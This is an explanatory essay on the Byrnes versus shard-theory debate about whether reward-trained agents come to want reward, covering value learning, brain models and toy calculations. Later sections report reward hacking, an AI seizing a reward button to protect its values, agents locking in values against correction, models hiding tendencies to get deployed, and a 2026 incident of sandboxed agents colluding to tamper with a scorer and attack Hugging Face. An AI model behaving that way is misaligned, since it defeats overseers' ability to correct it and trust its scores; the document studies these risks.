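# Steven Byrnes and the shard theorists on reward and how human values form

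## What each side believed by mid-2022

In 2022 and 2023, AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued about how reward shapes what a mind comes to want. Most of the debate took place on LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI. Their practical concern was alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to have the aims or behaviour its designers intend. Engineers train many AI systems with rewards, and all three researchers think the human brain also learns partly from rewards, which it computes for itself. If so, people are the only known case of general intelligence trained this way, and how they form their values may show how reward shapes a learner's values.

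The podcast Brain Inspired introduced Byrnes as a physicist who turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety (*BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, 2022). He studies the brain's algorithms because engineers might build an AGI that runs on something similar. Turner wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning and was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, described him as a leading researcher behind shard theory, an attempt to find what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

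By mid-2022, Byrnes and the shard theorists agreed that people learn most of their values after birth, under the influence of reward, and that a learner trained on reward won't necessarily end up wanting reward itself. They disagreed about how widely that second point holds, how much of human motivation is innate, and whether the human example suggests that aligning AI is easy.

### Reward, value and credit

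Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a numerical signal, the reward, changes how a learner acts in the future. The reward function is the rule that computes the reward. It is code in a computer program and a circuit in a brain.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, uses the example of going out for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers a reward in the diner's brain. The diner's expectation of how good the meal would be came from the value function, which is the learner's learned estimate of how good a situation, thought or plan is, counting rewards still to come. If the pizza is better than expected, a process called credit assignment determines what should change in the diner's brain. Turner's candidates for credit include the thought that seeing friends will be fun, the thought that the shop is nearby, and the routine for taking out a wallet. Whatever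 gets the credit becomes more likely to recur in similar situations. The diner's value function and habits remain changed after the brief reward ends.

The simplest rule for updating such an estimate is

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − reward predicted)

The difference in the brackets is the reward prediction error. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far a single error moves the estimate. If the diner predicted a reward of 4 and received 10, with a learning rate of 0.25, the new estimate is 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.5. An equally good second visit raises it to 5.5 + 0.25 × 4.5 = 6.625. The estimate approaches 10 in smaller and smaller steps. Once the prediction matches the reward, the error is zero and learning stops, however large the reward is. A pizza worth less than predicted gives a negative error and lowers the estimate.

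This version handles only rewards that arrive immediately. Temporal-difference learning extends it by counting the estimated value of the next moment as part of the reward just received. Over many visits, some of the value of the first bite passes back to the sight of the shop, and from there to the decision to go out.

RL methods also differ in whether the learner plans. Model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, adjust behaviour directly. The system acts and collects reward, and the algorithm makes the actions that did better than usual more probable. In model-based RL, the agent uses a model of the world to predict the results of several plans and chooses among them. For example, a purely model-free diner walks to the pizza shop because walking there was rewarded before, while a model-based diner who hears that the shop has moved can work out a new route that has never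 been reinforced.

Byrnes distinguished model-based from model-free agents in an earlier post, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021). In the model-based agents he describes, programmers deliberately build the world model and the value function as separate structures, so planning "definitely happens". Whether a model-free system plans depends on what its network happens to learn. Byrnes adds that the agent cannot query the reward function about hypothetical cases. It learns what is rewarding only through experience, as when someone dreads seeing a film again and then enjoys it more than the first time. Turner, by contrast, began his analysis with model-free methods and looked at a few model-based ones afterwards.

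### Byrnes's two-part brain

In the 2021 post, Byrnes explains model-based RL with an imaginary agent called DEDRA, who starts with no desires. A "little demon" in her head sees the reward signal and edits what she wants. If she attaches 10 points of desire to an event and the event brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire. The demon represents the update rule and credit assignment, and Byrnes deliberately makes it stupid. It doesn't understand the world or what the desires mean, so it uses rules of thumb, such as adjusting her desire for whatever she is thinking about at the time.

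Together, the agent and demon form a system that tends towards more reward. On her own, DEDRA pursues the things she has come to desire, and she can desire only what her world model has a concept for. Byrnes concluded that a planning agent of this kind is generally not trying to maximize its reward signal, and he remarked that even experts sometimes talk loosely as if it were. Turner quotes that remark and credits Byrnes with briefly making part of the same point, but he thinks many of those experts hold a false belief rather than merely speaking loosely.

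Byrnes worked out the neuroscience in a 15-part series in 2022. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*, his post marking the end of the series, compares the safety-relevant aspects of a brain-like AGI to "actor-critic" model-based RL, in which an actor proposes actions and a critic, the value function, scores them. He has since revised the series substantially (see *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*), so some of the current wording was written after the dispute.

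The third post, *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, divides the brain by whether a region learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless early in life and become useful only through learning. More than 90% of the brain by volume learns this way, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Byrnes calls this part the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which holds species-specific instructions set by the genome. Some of these act directly on the body, such as the one that causes goosebumps in the cold. Others supply reward. When the body is short of food, for example, the Steering Subsystem begins to reward the cortex for getting some. Byrnes calls the components of this innate reward function innate drives. They are his main explanation for why a human and a squirrel turn out so differently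 despite having roughly similar learning algorithms. For example, the squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while the human's might reward high social status.

In this design, the innate part has no direct access to what the learned part knows. The genome cannot wire a reaction to the neurons that represent debt, popularity or soy sauce, because which neurons come to represent those things is settled only during life. Byrnes thinks this is why the brain processes vision twice. Mice flee from an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means a bird. The detector for that shape has to be in the brainstem, where the genome can wire it to running away, but the genome cannot do the same for an abstract idea.

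His solution is in the sixth post, *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation*, which follows a single thought through the brain:

1. The cortex, which Byrnes calls the Thought Generator, produces a thought. It might be a plan, a memory or an interpretation of what the eyes see.
2. Hundreds or thousands of small learned predictors, the Thought Assessors, score it. Each has learned from experience to predict one particular signal from the Steering Subsystem. For the thought "I'm going to eat candy right now", one of them predicts a sweet taste.
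3. The Steering Subsystem combines these scores with information of its own, such as hunger or pain, and computes a valence, an overall verdict of good or bad.
4. A thought with high valence persists and can start to control behaviour. A thought with low valence vanishes, and the cortex produces another.
5. The signals from the Steering Subsystem also train the predictors to predict better and the cortex to produce thoughts that score well.

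The scores let a simple innate circuit respond to a complicated learned idea without understanding it. One of the predictors predicts the valence, which makes it the closest thing in the model to a textbook value function. The Steering Subsystem usually uses this prediction, but it can override it. Byrnes's example is an experiment on animals deprived of salt. Past experience makes the predicted valence negative, but another predictor signals that salt is coming. The Steering Subsystem detects the salt shortage and makes the valence positive instead, so the animal changes its behaviour without new trial and error.

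Reward and value are therefore less separate in Byrnes's model of the brain than in the pizza example. He describes the final valence as a "weird mixture" of the two and notes that rewards in the brain depend on what the animal is thinking as well as on what it does. He still calls the system model-based RL in a minimal sense, because learning from reward turns hunger into an explicit desire for lunch at McDonald's, and planning turns that desire into a walk to the bus.

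Byrnes presents this account as his own view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls it a remarkable synthesis of the literature, but the essay's author was a sympathetic reader, having proposed since 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals for the cortex.

### Shard theory in 2022

Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) start from a view of the brain much like Byrnes's. Their sequence of posts, *Shard Theory*, opened in July 2022 and also lists Charles Foster and Logan Smith as authors. In their main statement on human values, which followed that September, Pope and Turner make three assumptions. First, the fine wiring of the cortex starts out mostly random, a point for which they refer readers to Byrnes's second post. Second, the brain learns by self-supervised learning, constantly predicting its next experiences and correcting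 itself when it is wrong. Third, a fixed, innate reward system reinforces the thoughts and routines that led to reward.

Predictive learning supplies the concepts, since reward comes too seldom to teach a newborn what a room or a friend is. Reward then selects among the thoughts that use those concepts. The innate circuits that produce reward are crude. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), suggests that they detect only simple sensory cues, such as sugar on the tongue, and that credit assignment might be as simple as strengthening every computation that started in the last 30 seconds.

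CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short notice about Pope and Turner's work, uses a friend's smile to illustrate how values form. Seeing a friend smile activates the brain's reward circuitry. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, perhaps the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a "friendship-shard", which inclines them towards the friend's company, most strongly when the friend is nearby. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in contexts like those in which reward reinforced it.

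Pope and Turner use "value" for any contextual influence of this sort, so a fondness for doughnuts counts as one. Values in this sense differ from the value function in RL textbooks, which is a running estimate of future reward.

Shards begin as little more than reflexes. In Udell's version, a baby gets a lollipop onto his tongue by luck, and the reward strengthens whatever circuits respond to seeing a bright red disk. If crying brings a lollipop close enough to see, the reward reinforces the crying too, and the two routines link up. As the child's world model improves, the linked routines can use it, for instance to look for sweets that are out of sight. Shards then compete to influence decisions. LawrenceC's digest *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022) describes shards, which by default do no planning of their own, as making "bids" to a planner for the kinds of plans that used to lead to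 their reinforcement.

Pope and Turner support the theory mainly by using it to explain familiar behaviour. Most people would ruin a pair of shoes to save a child drowning nearby, but few give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. On their account, the rewards that built concern for children came mostly from face-to-face encounters, so the shard is most active in those encounters. The explanation is neat, but it comes after the fact, and evolutionary psychologists have their own explanation of the same behaviour. Udell grants that the theory has no good account of how people get better over the years at learning from their mistakes, and he thinks it will probably fail.

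### Common ground and differences

The two accounts agree on most of the mechanism. In both, a small innate system that does not understand the world trains a large learned system that does, and a person's eventual desires are defined in terms of learned concepts. The friend's smile would fit easily into Byrnes's model. An innate circuit with its own crude visual processing would detect something like a smile, and the reward would change how attractive the idea of the friend's company is. Years later, in *Social drives 1*, Byrnes defined a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself, which is close to Pope and Turner's view.

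The two sides differ, at least in emphasis, on how much is innate. LawrenceC's digest described Byrnes's Steering Subsystem as having complex drives such as disgust and awe built in, and the shard theorists' brain as having only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions built in. Byrnes replied in the comments that the contrast was confused and that he more or less accepted the second description. But he puts more into the innate reward function than the shard theorists do, probably dozens of drives, and he expects some of them to underlie love, guilt and the sense of fairness. Pope and Turner hope to explain most of that with simple rewards and a great deal of learning.

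They also describe decisions differently. In Byrnes's model, the ability to plan is part of the brain's design, and a single overall valence determines whether a thought stays. In shard theory, the planner also has to be learned through reward, and many separate influences pull on it. The two views overlap somewhat, since Byrnes endorses a description of the lamprey, an eel-like fish, in which brain regions for hunting, fleeing and resting compete for control of the muscles and the region with the strongest claim gets it. He thinks something similar happens in people while a thought is forming. But he argues that people also compare whole thoughts one after another, as when someone decides to go to the gym, then thinks of going to the café instead, and keeps whichever idea scores better.

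## July 2022: does a trained agent come to want its reward?

### Turner's argument

In July 2022, Turner published *Reward is not the optimization target*, which contains the pizza example. The essay argued against an assumption he had held throughout his doctorate, that a very capable agent trained on reward will end up trying to get reward. Turner called such an agent a reward optimizer and defined it by its choices. It would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

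Turner predicts that trained agents won't come to value the reward signal for its own sake as their main aim. He also thinks designers should treat the reward function as a schedule of reinforcement. They often treat it as a statement of how good each outcome is, for instance how good it is to have all the trash put away. But each reward changes the network slightly, and designers should ask what those changes produce in the network.

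The first claim depends on credit assignment. If the diner is thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" instead of thinking about friends, the reward strengthens that thought, and after enough meals the diner may care about reward itself. Turner accepts that this can happen but sees no reason to expect it by default. He also concedes in a footnote that most people would probably rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He doesn't equate pleasure with reward, but this choice is uncomfortably close to his own test.

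Turner's second example is an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts trash in a can. He calls reward the "cognition-updater" to strip it of its pleasant associations. The AI eventually learns what the button does. Past rewards have strengthened only its thoughts about trash, so it has no motive to press the button itself. It has a motive not to, because pressing would make it keener on pressing buttons and it would put away less trash. Pope added that the AI might still seize the button to stop people from changing its values, but he classed that as seeking power. An AI might also press the button by accident early in training, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee the effect.

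Turner answers the objection that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects agents that collect a lot of it. He replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that try to maximize it. He also argues that selection for reward is equally strong selection for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects equally. This argument requires the three to always occur together during training, a condition his critics soon attacked.

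Another objection comes from convergence theorems, which prove that certain RL algorithms reach the best possible policy. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table with an estimate V for every state of the world. In its simplest form it repeatedly applies the rule

V(state) = the highest value, over all available actions, of (immediate reward + γ × V(next state))

where γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a state worth 100 that lies ten steps away contributes about 35 to the value of the present state. Turner imagines a hugely rewarding drug on the far side of the world. Its value spreads back through the table until the agent sets off to get it.

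An agent that learns from experience gets such a guarantee only if it keeps trying every action. An agent that did this in the real world would quickly kill itself, so designers will build agents that don't explore everything. Such an agent may never try wireheading (seizing or stimulating the source of reward directly), just as a person may never try cocaine. Turner made an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximizer, but thought it irrelevant to practical alignment.

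Turner concluded that researchers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize and should study what training reinforces. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who had earlier changed his mind in a similar direction, thought Turner put this far too strongly and overestimated how many people had made the mistake.

### Byrnes's narrower claim and the exchange with Christiano

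Commenting on Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, Byrnes basically agreed with the essay but refused to generalize about RL agents. He followed the blogger nostalgebraist, who had described RL as a way of stating a problem. Almost any task fits that description, so the algorithms that solve such problems have little in common. Byrnes said he would have written about a class of model-based algorithms that includes human learning within a lifetime. He would also have said that the agent "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward, where Turner said it won't. He saw no argument that ruled the possibility out.

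The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with more of the essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, it will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, should therefore favour reward-seeking over time. Christiano also thought the human example was weak evidence, because much more than RL seems to be going on in people. For instance, wanting one's children to succeed and fearing death didn't look to him like products of reward.

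Byrnes answered that the code for any model-based RL agent also contains much besides the reward update, including a predictive model and the reward function itself, and programmers still call it an RL agent. He agreed that reward is not the only influence on human goals, but thought it was an outsized one. He also argued that a learner that explored perfectly would try dropping an anvil on its head, and would take cocaine many times and become addicted. Designers will want an agent that can foresee the harm and decline the anvil, and the same foresight lets it decline the cocaine.

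Christiano replied that incomplete exploration could teach an agent to value the task over reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice. He called that an extremely strong condition. Real reward signals contain errors, and each error favours an agent that pursues reward.

Byrnes thought an agent might keep valuing its task indefinitely if finishing the task strongly matched getting reward in the first few examples, even if the match was imperfect overall. After those examples, the agent might like the idea of finishing the task, the idea of reward, or both, and he considered the outcome hard to predict. If it mostly likes finishing the task, and by then is intelligent and understands its own situation, it can deliberately avoid situations where finishing the task and getting reward don't go together. It would do this because it foresees that those situations would change what it wants,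 and almost any goal gives an agent a reason to protect that goal.

Byrnes was glad that an agent's foresight might let it permanently avoid wireheading, but very unhappy that the same foresight might lead it to lock in its values, including bad ones, before they were exactly what its programmers wanted.

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, found Byrnes's story plausible where reward and task agree almost perfectly apart from a few extreme cases, such as the AI seizing control of the reward. He found it less plausible where small mismatches are everywhere. An AI trained on human ratings, for example, can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like, so it cannot avoid the mismatch by staying away from a few situations. Byrnes answered that training need not produce the behaviour with slightly higher reward, since other features of the training algorithm can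 favour the lower-scoring behaviour.

### A numerical illustration

A toy calculation makes the disagreement easier to follow. It is an illustration and does not model any real system. Suppose an agent scores plans by

value = a × (trash put away) + b × (reward signal fires)

where each item in brackets is 1 if the agent expects it to happen and 0 if not. Both weights start at 0, the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.25. After each event, the agent adds 0.25 × the prediction error to the weight of every concept that was active.

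In the first case, the agent starts with no concept of reward. Putting away trash raises a to 0.25, then to about 0.44, and eventually to 1. The agent learns what reward is only after that. The next time it puts away trash, it predicts a reward of 1 and receives 1, so the error is 0 and b stays at 0. A plan to press the button without doing the task scores 0.

In the second case, the agent has both concepts from the start. The two concepts share the credit for every reward, and each weight settles at 0.5, so the agent now values reward alone as much as the task alone.

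| History | a | b | Task without reward | Reward without task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns about reward after a reaches 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has both concepts from the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First case, then one real button press | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

The last row shows why Byrnes's agent stays away from the button. Pressing it brings a reward of 1 when the agent's value estimate was 0, and the error raises b to 0.25. If the agent then keeps alternating between the button and the trash, the errors disappear only when a falls to 0 and b rises to 1, because the reward signal is the only thing present every time. This is a small example of Christiano's worry. Byrnes answers that an agent with foresight may never press the button in the first place.

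### Raspberries and blueberries

Turner gave Christiano a similar example. An agent has learned to collect raspberries, which bring a reward of 1. A maze contains a blueberry with a reward of 100. The agent predicts that eating the blueberry would turn it into an agent that wants blueberries, so it never enters the maze, and training never makes that change.

Jacob Cannell, another commenter, thought this combination of abilities bizarre. An agent that can predict how the blueberry would change it can also predict the large reward, and he expected any sensible model-based agent to go for the blueberry. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, an existing planning system, would do so. Turner replied that people recognized vices as self-reinforcing habits long before anyone knew about reward circuits in the brain. Cannell is right if the agent ranks its plans by predicted reward, but an agent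 that ranks them by its current learned values can foresee the reward and still decline the blueberry.

A different puzzle came from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on trained systems that pursue their own goals. Its reasoning seems to imply that an agent that loves raspberries should collect the blueberries to protect its love of raspberries. Byrnes explained that the two predictions assume different updates.

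In the paper's setting, the algorithm updates a model-free agent at the end of each episode, a complete run through the task. This resembles evolution, which favours or removes whole organisms. Byrnes compares the agent to an animal with a gene for wanting raspberries. If the animal wants raspberries to be eaten in the long run, it should have as many descendants as possible, because they will carry the gene. Likewise, the trained agent should earn as much reward as it can, so that the update preserves its whole policy, including its taste for raspberries.

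Byrnes had in mind a model-based agent that learns online, continuously as it acts. Updates then change particular desires within one learner, so eating blueberries strengthens its desire for blueberries. An agent that wants to keep loving raspberries should avoid blueberries, as a person avoids an addictive drug. The wish to keep a goal can therefore lead an agent to seek reward or avoid it, depending on when and how the algorithm updates.

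### Does the claim cover people and language models?

Turner later narrowed the essay twice. He had originally written that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. In November 2022, he added a note that this is not true in general of policy gradient methods, and rewrote the passage to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. In September 2023, he added that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. Byrnes would have restricted the claim to model-based agents instead.

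The writer Gwern thought Turner had conceded so much in the second edit that the essay no longer mattered. He argued that the model-free case doesn't cover people, because they plan, or large language models (LLMs), because they learn from text written by people who plan. He thought the essay had done harm, because readers came away believing something much broader than Turner could defend.

Gwern also argued that model-free training can produce a planner. His example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. REINFORCE trains a simple network, which learns to pull the left lever. When the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly changes it. This network fits Turner's description. REINFORCE then trains a network that has memory and receives its recent rewards as input. During this training, the reward sometimes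 moves. After the reward moves, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches without any change to its weights, because it has learned to infer where the reward is. Gwern granted that, conversely, a model-based algorithm can learn something that doesn't optimize reward.

Turner replied that he had analysed only the model-free case but that the lesson applied more broadly. He agreed that a system optimizes reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search for the highest reward. He argued that this does not describe AlphaZero, the game-playing program that combines search with a learned evaluation of positions, because it plays extremely well even without the search.

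Gwern's example shows that model-free training can produce more than fixed habits. It doesn't settle whether the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Testing that requires a situation where doing the task conflicts with getting the reward, and in the lever game getting the reward is the only task.

### Reward hacking and the evidence since

By 2025, LLMs trained with RL were often cheating on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. He replied in December 2025 that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In reward optimization, the system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that computes it. In specification gaming, it meets the literal requirements of a task in an unintended way, for example by hardcoding the answers to a test. Turner judged that nearly everything observed so far was specification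 gaming, which his 2022 essay was not about.

Olli Järviniemi, who had reviewed the 2022 essay favourably, retracted the review and later restored it with a clarification. He still agreed that it is not true by definition that agents seek reward, but he counted cheating on tests by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, as a real case of reward-seeking, whereas Turner classed the same model's behaviour as specification gaming.

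Turner's main evidence was a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that led it towards tampering with its own reward function. By his count, the model tampered in 8 of 33,000 trials. That is weak evidence about newer systems, and tampering is only one form of reward optimization. An agent can also choose ordinary actions because they bring reward, and Turner acknowledged that nobody knew how to test for this reliably. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might value reward, but it might also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, copying how its training text describes AIs, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

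Turner also withdrew one of his 2022 arguments. He had reasoned that an agent learns about reward only after it has formed other goals, as people do. But an LLM has read about reward before RL begins, so RL can strengthen thoughts about reward from the first step. In the toy calculation, this moves the agent from the first case to the second. Partly for this reason, Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He also thinks that models may absorb the stereotype that clever AIs always chase reward, and that deliberately making an LLM prioritize reward would probably be easy.

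He still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. To count against this prediction, a published result must show a system that chooses reward without task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, and its preference must come from standard RL, without instructions or demonstrations that teach it to seek reward. He also makes a second prediction with a stricter test, which requires evidence that the system was not imitating stories about misbehaving AI.

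An incident in July 2026 came closer to these conditions than hardcoded tests do. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. The agents had found a general way to cheat within hours, but they wrongly thought the scorer might fail them for obvious cheating.

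These agents worked hard to influence the scoring process, so the low rate from 2024 doesn't predict what recent agents will try. The incident still doesn't meet Turner's conditions. The score came from an evaluation, and the transcripts don't show that standard RL made the agents prefer reward to the task. Some "sacrificial" agents also ended their own runs to send the others information about the scorer, which is odd for an agent that cares only about its own reward.

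*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published the same month as Turner's reassessment, explains why behaviour in training reveals so little about motives. RL strengthens any motive whose resulting behaviour earns reward. Three kinds of agent could therefore do equally well in training:

- one that wants reward, or something closely tied to being selected;
- one that wants something else in the long term and collects reward so that developers will deploy it;
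- one with a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce high-reward behaviour.

The patchwork of motives is close to what shard theory predicts. It does worse on unfamiliar tasks, where an agent that aims directly at reward has an advantage, so varied training should favour more general motives. This is a version of Christiano's argument with a weaker conclusion. Current training doesn't push models to the highest possible reward, so habits from pretraining can survive. If the reward is flawed, the motives that developers intend don't earn the highest reward either.

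The same analysis describes a test that could separate some of these motives, in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for harmful or useless behaviour. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that cares more about keeping its influence after deployment declines and hides the tendency, so declining doesn't prove that a model's motives are good. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several related motives plausible, so a test for reward-seeking alone could miss them.

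A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives. Byrnes's answer to Christiano depended on such reflection, because his agent thinks about what an experience would do to its values and then avoids the experience. But reflection doesn't necessarily keep motives stable. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that initially selfish and unambitious reward-like motives could become coordinated, long-term aims during deployment, as copies of a model share context and communicate.

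## From late 2022: what reward builds in a learner, and how much is innate

### Many shards or one value function

In August 2022, Byrnes commented on Udell's overview of shard theory. He agreed that model-based RL tends to give an agent a mess of desires and aversions that may contradict each other, and that an agent with enough foresight will protect its current desires. But he objected to the word "values" and thought "desires" or "preferences" would fit the theory better.

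Turner defended using the word "value" broadly with an example about COVID tests. He had once tested positive and realized he would have to isolate alone. He said he might therefore have a narrow "value" against taking such tests, active only when he considers taking one. Byrnes said he would call that an aversion, and Turner accepted that his definition had a real drawback.

Turner also argued that shard theory rules some things out. In experiments on obedience, people follow cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Turner's explanation is that they were rewarded most strongly for deferring in similar situations in the past. It would count against shard theory if ordinary people became especially deferential around chihuahuas. But that would also count against any theory in which people learn deference from experience, so the example doesn't favour shard theory in particular.

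Udell expected shards to bargain, so that a few shards for human values could secure a share of the future even in an AI with many alien ones. Byrnes's other objection was that an AI examining its own desires might erase some of them to become more coherent, as people try to rid themselves of a taste for junk food. The erased desires might include the ones about human flourishing. Designers could try to give the AI a preference against doing this, but he thought that would be harder to train. Designers can guess what an AI is thinking about when it is looking at something, and reward it accordingly, but they would need powerful tools for reading its internal activity when it is thinking about its own preferences.

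The technical difference is easier to see in symbols. In shard theory, the pull towards a plan is roughly

pull(plan) = sum over shards of (activation in this situation × support for the plan)

In Byrnes's model, it is closer to

pull(plan) = V(everything in the current thought)

where V is one learned value function. Suppose someone has a friendship shard that gives 5 points to helping a friend. If the shard's activation is 1 when the friend is present and 0.1 when she is abroad, the plan scores 5 in one case and 0.5 in the other. A value function that has attached 5 points to the concept of helping her gives 5 in both.

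But a thought also includes the situation, so V could learn to give 5 and 0.5 as well. Fabien Roger, commenting on Pope and Turner's account of human values, objected on these grounds that shards add no predictions to the statement that V is a neural network. He seems right about what learners can represent, so to be useful, shard theory has to predict what they usually learn.

To predict how someone will respond to a new situation, a shard theorist asks which past rewards came in similar situations, and expects the influences those rewards built to be the most active. Byrnes asks which concepts are in the person's thought. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) explains that training the value function V on one thought also changes its output for thoughts with similar internal representations. If a person receives her first letter from a friend she has only ever met face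 to face, the thought of the friend should keep much of the value it gained when they met. Shard theory can predict the same for an adult whose shards share a rich world model, so the disagreement is mostly about how strongly the original context still matters.

Turner and his collaborators later looked for shards in a small network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Changing different internal channels had different effects on its behaviour, and Turner concluded that the team had probably found shards. This is decent evidence that policy gradient training can produce several goals tied to context. It is less relevant to Byrnes's model, because this network had no planner choosing among thoughts.

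### What the genome can specify

Both sides think the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, which raises the question of how evolution could make people care about anything abstract. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) compares evolution's problem to that of an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree, but the engineer can't know before training which circuits will encode it, so they can't write code that reads it. Similarly, the genome can't specify in advance which circuits will encode the concept of death, so it can't specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and makes them afraid.

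Turner draws the same conclusion about circuits that would detect thoughts of cheating on a partner, a sunk cost, or another person's higher status. But the genome can wire circuits to the senses, because nerve cells from the eye arrive at predictable places, so a detector for cute faces that triggers reward seems plausible to him.

He sets out three possibilities, at least one of which must be true:

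- the genome solved the problem in a way that engineers could copy;
- it solved the problem in a way that they can't copy;
- it can't directly reach most of the interesting contents of human thought.

Turner favours the last of these. He cites people blind from birth as evidence against the idea that concepts form in roughly the same relative positions in everyone's brain, which would let a circuit find them by location. Blind people's brains organize their functions very differently, yet blind people care about others. Turner first put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events below 4%. He raised it to 8% after talking with Richard Ngo and then lowered it to 3%, partly because of an old dispute about instinct in which researchers traced a chick's "innate" pecking back to movements inside the egg.

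Commenters on *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* proposed ways around the obstacle. One suggested that the genome could store something like a few compressed examples of a tree and then find whichever neurons respond to them most. Another pointed to imprinting, in which a simple circuit in a chick detects a large moving thing nearby and the chick learns to follow it. That thing is usually its parent but sometimes a human. Pope accepted imprinting but said that it works through the senses and so doesn't show that the genome can find an abstract concept.

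Another criticism was that circuits for regulating the body evolved long before the cortex. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from those circuits, which ties its concepts to them from the start. For example, the thought of a dangerous man with a weapon sets off an old bodily fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but he knew of no evidence that this connection gives the genome meaningful access to abstract concepts.

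Byrnes's learned predictors work similarly, since innate circuits respond to the predictors' outputs and never have to find the concepts. But each predictor needs a training signal that the innate part can detect on its own. Tasting food can train a predictor of salivation, but nobody in the discussion had a comparable signal for deception.

Social instincts are the hardest case. Turner's essay cites a post in which Byrnes explains why they are difficult and calls this the symbol grounding problem. Envy, for example, depends on what someone believes about another person, and that belief is in the learned part of the brain, where the genome can't easily refer to it. Turner infers from much the same obstacle that the genome probably doesn't specify such reactions directly, while Byrnes expects specific innate social drives and looks for the indirect signals that could trigger them.

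Genetic evidence doesn't show which of them is right. An October 2022 critique, *The heritability of human values*, argued that shard theory gives genes too small a role. Byrnes replied in the comments that the innate reward function itself changes through development, as when sex drive rises at puberty. In his 2023 post *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he affirms both that genes significantly predict personality and that people acquire their goals through model-based RL within a lifetime. These claims are compatible because genes can affect the reward function and the learning process. But even a few simple innate rewards would produce heritable differences if they varied between people, so heritability can't show how elaborate the innate part is.

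### The salt-starved rats

Byrnes's example of the salt-deprived animals comes from an experiment that tests more directly whether learned value alone controls motivation. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever always appeared with a sound before the rats got a squirt of water in the mouth, about three times as salty as the sea. Another came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

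After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that make the brain react as if the body were short of salt. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever. When their salt levels had returned to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever.

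The basic update rule for a value estimate can't produce this result. Every experience had lowered the estimate for the salt lever, and the rats changed their behaviour before tasting salt in their new state, so no new reward had raised it.

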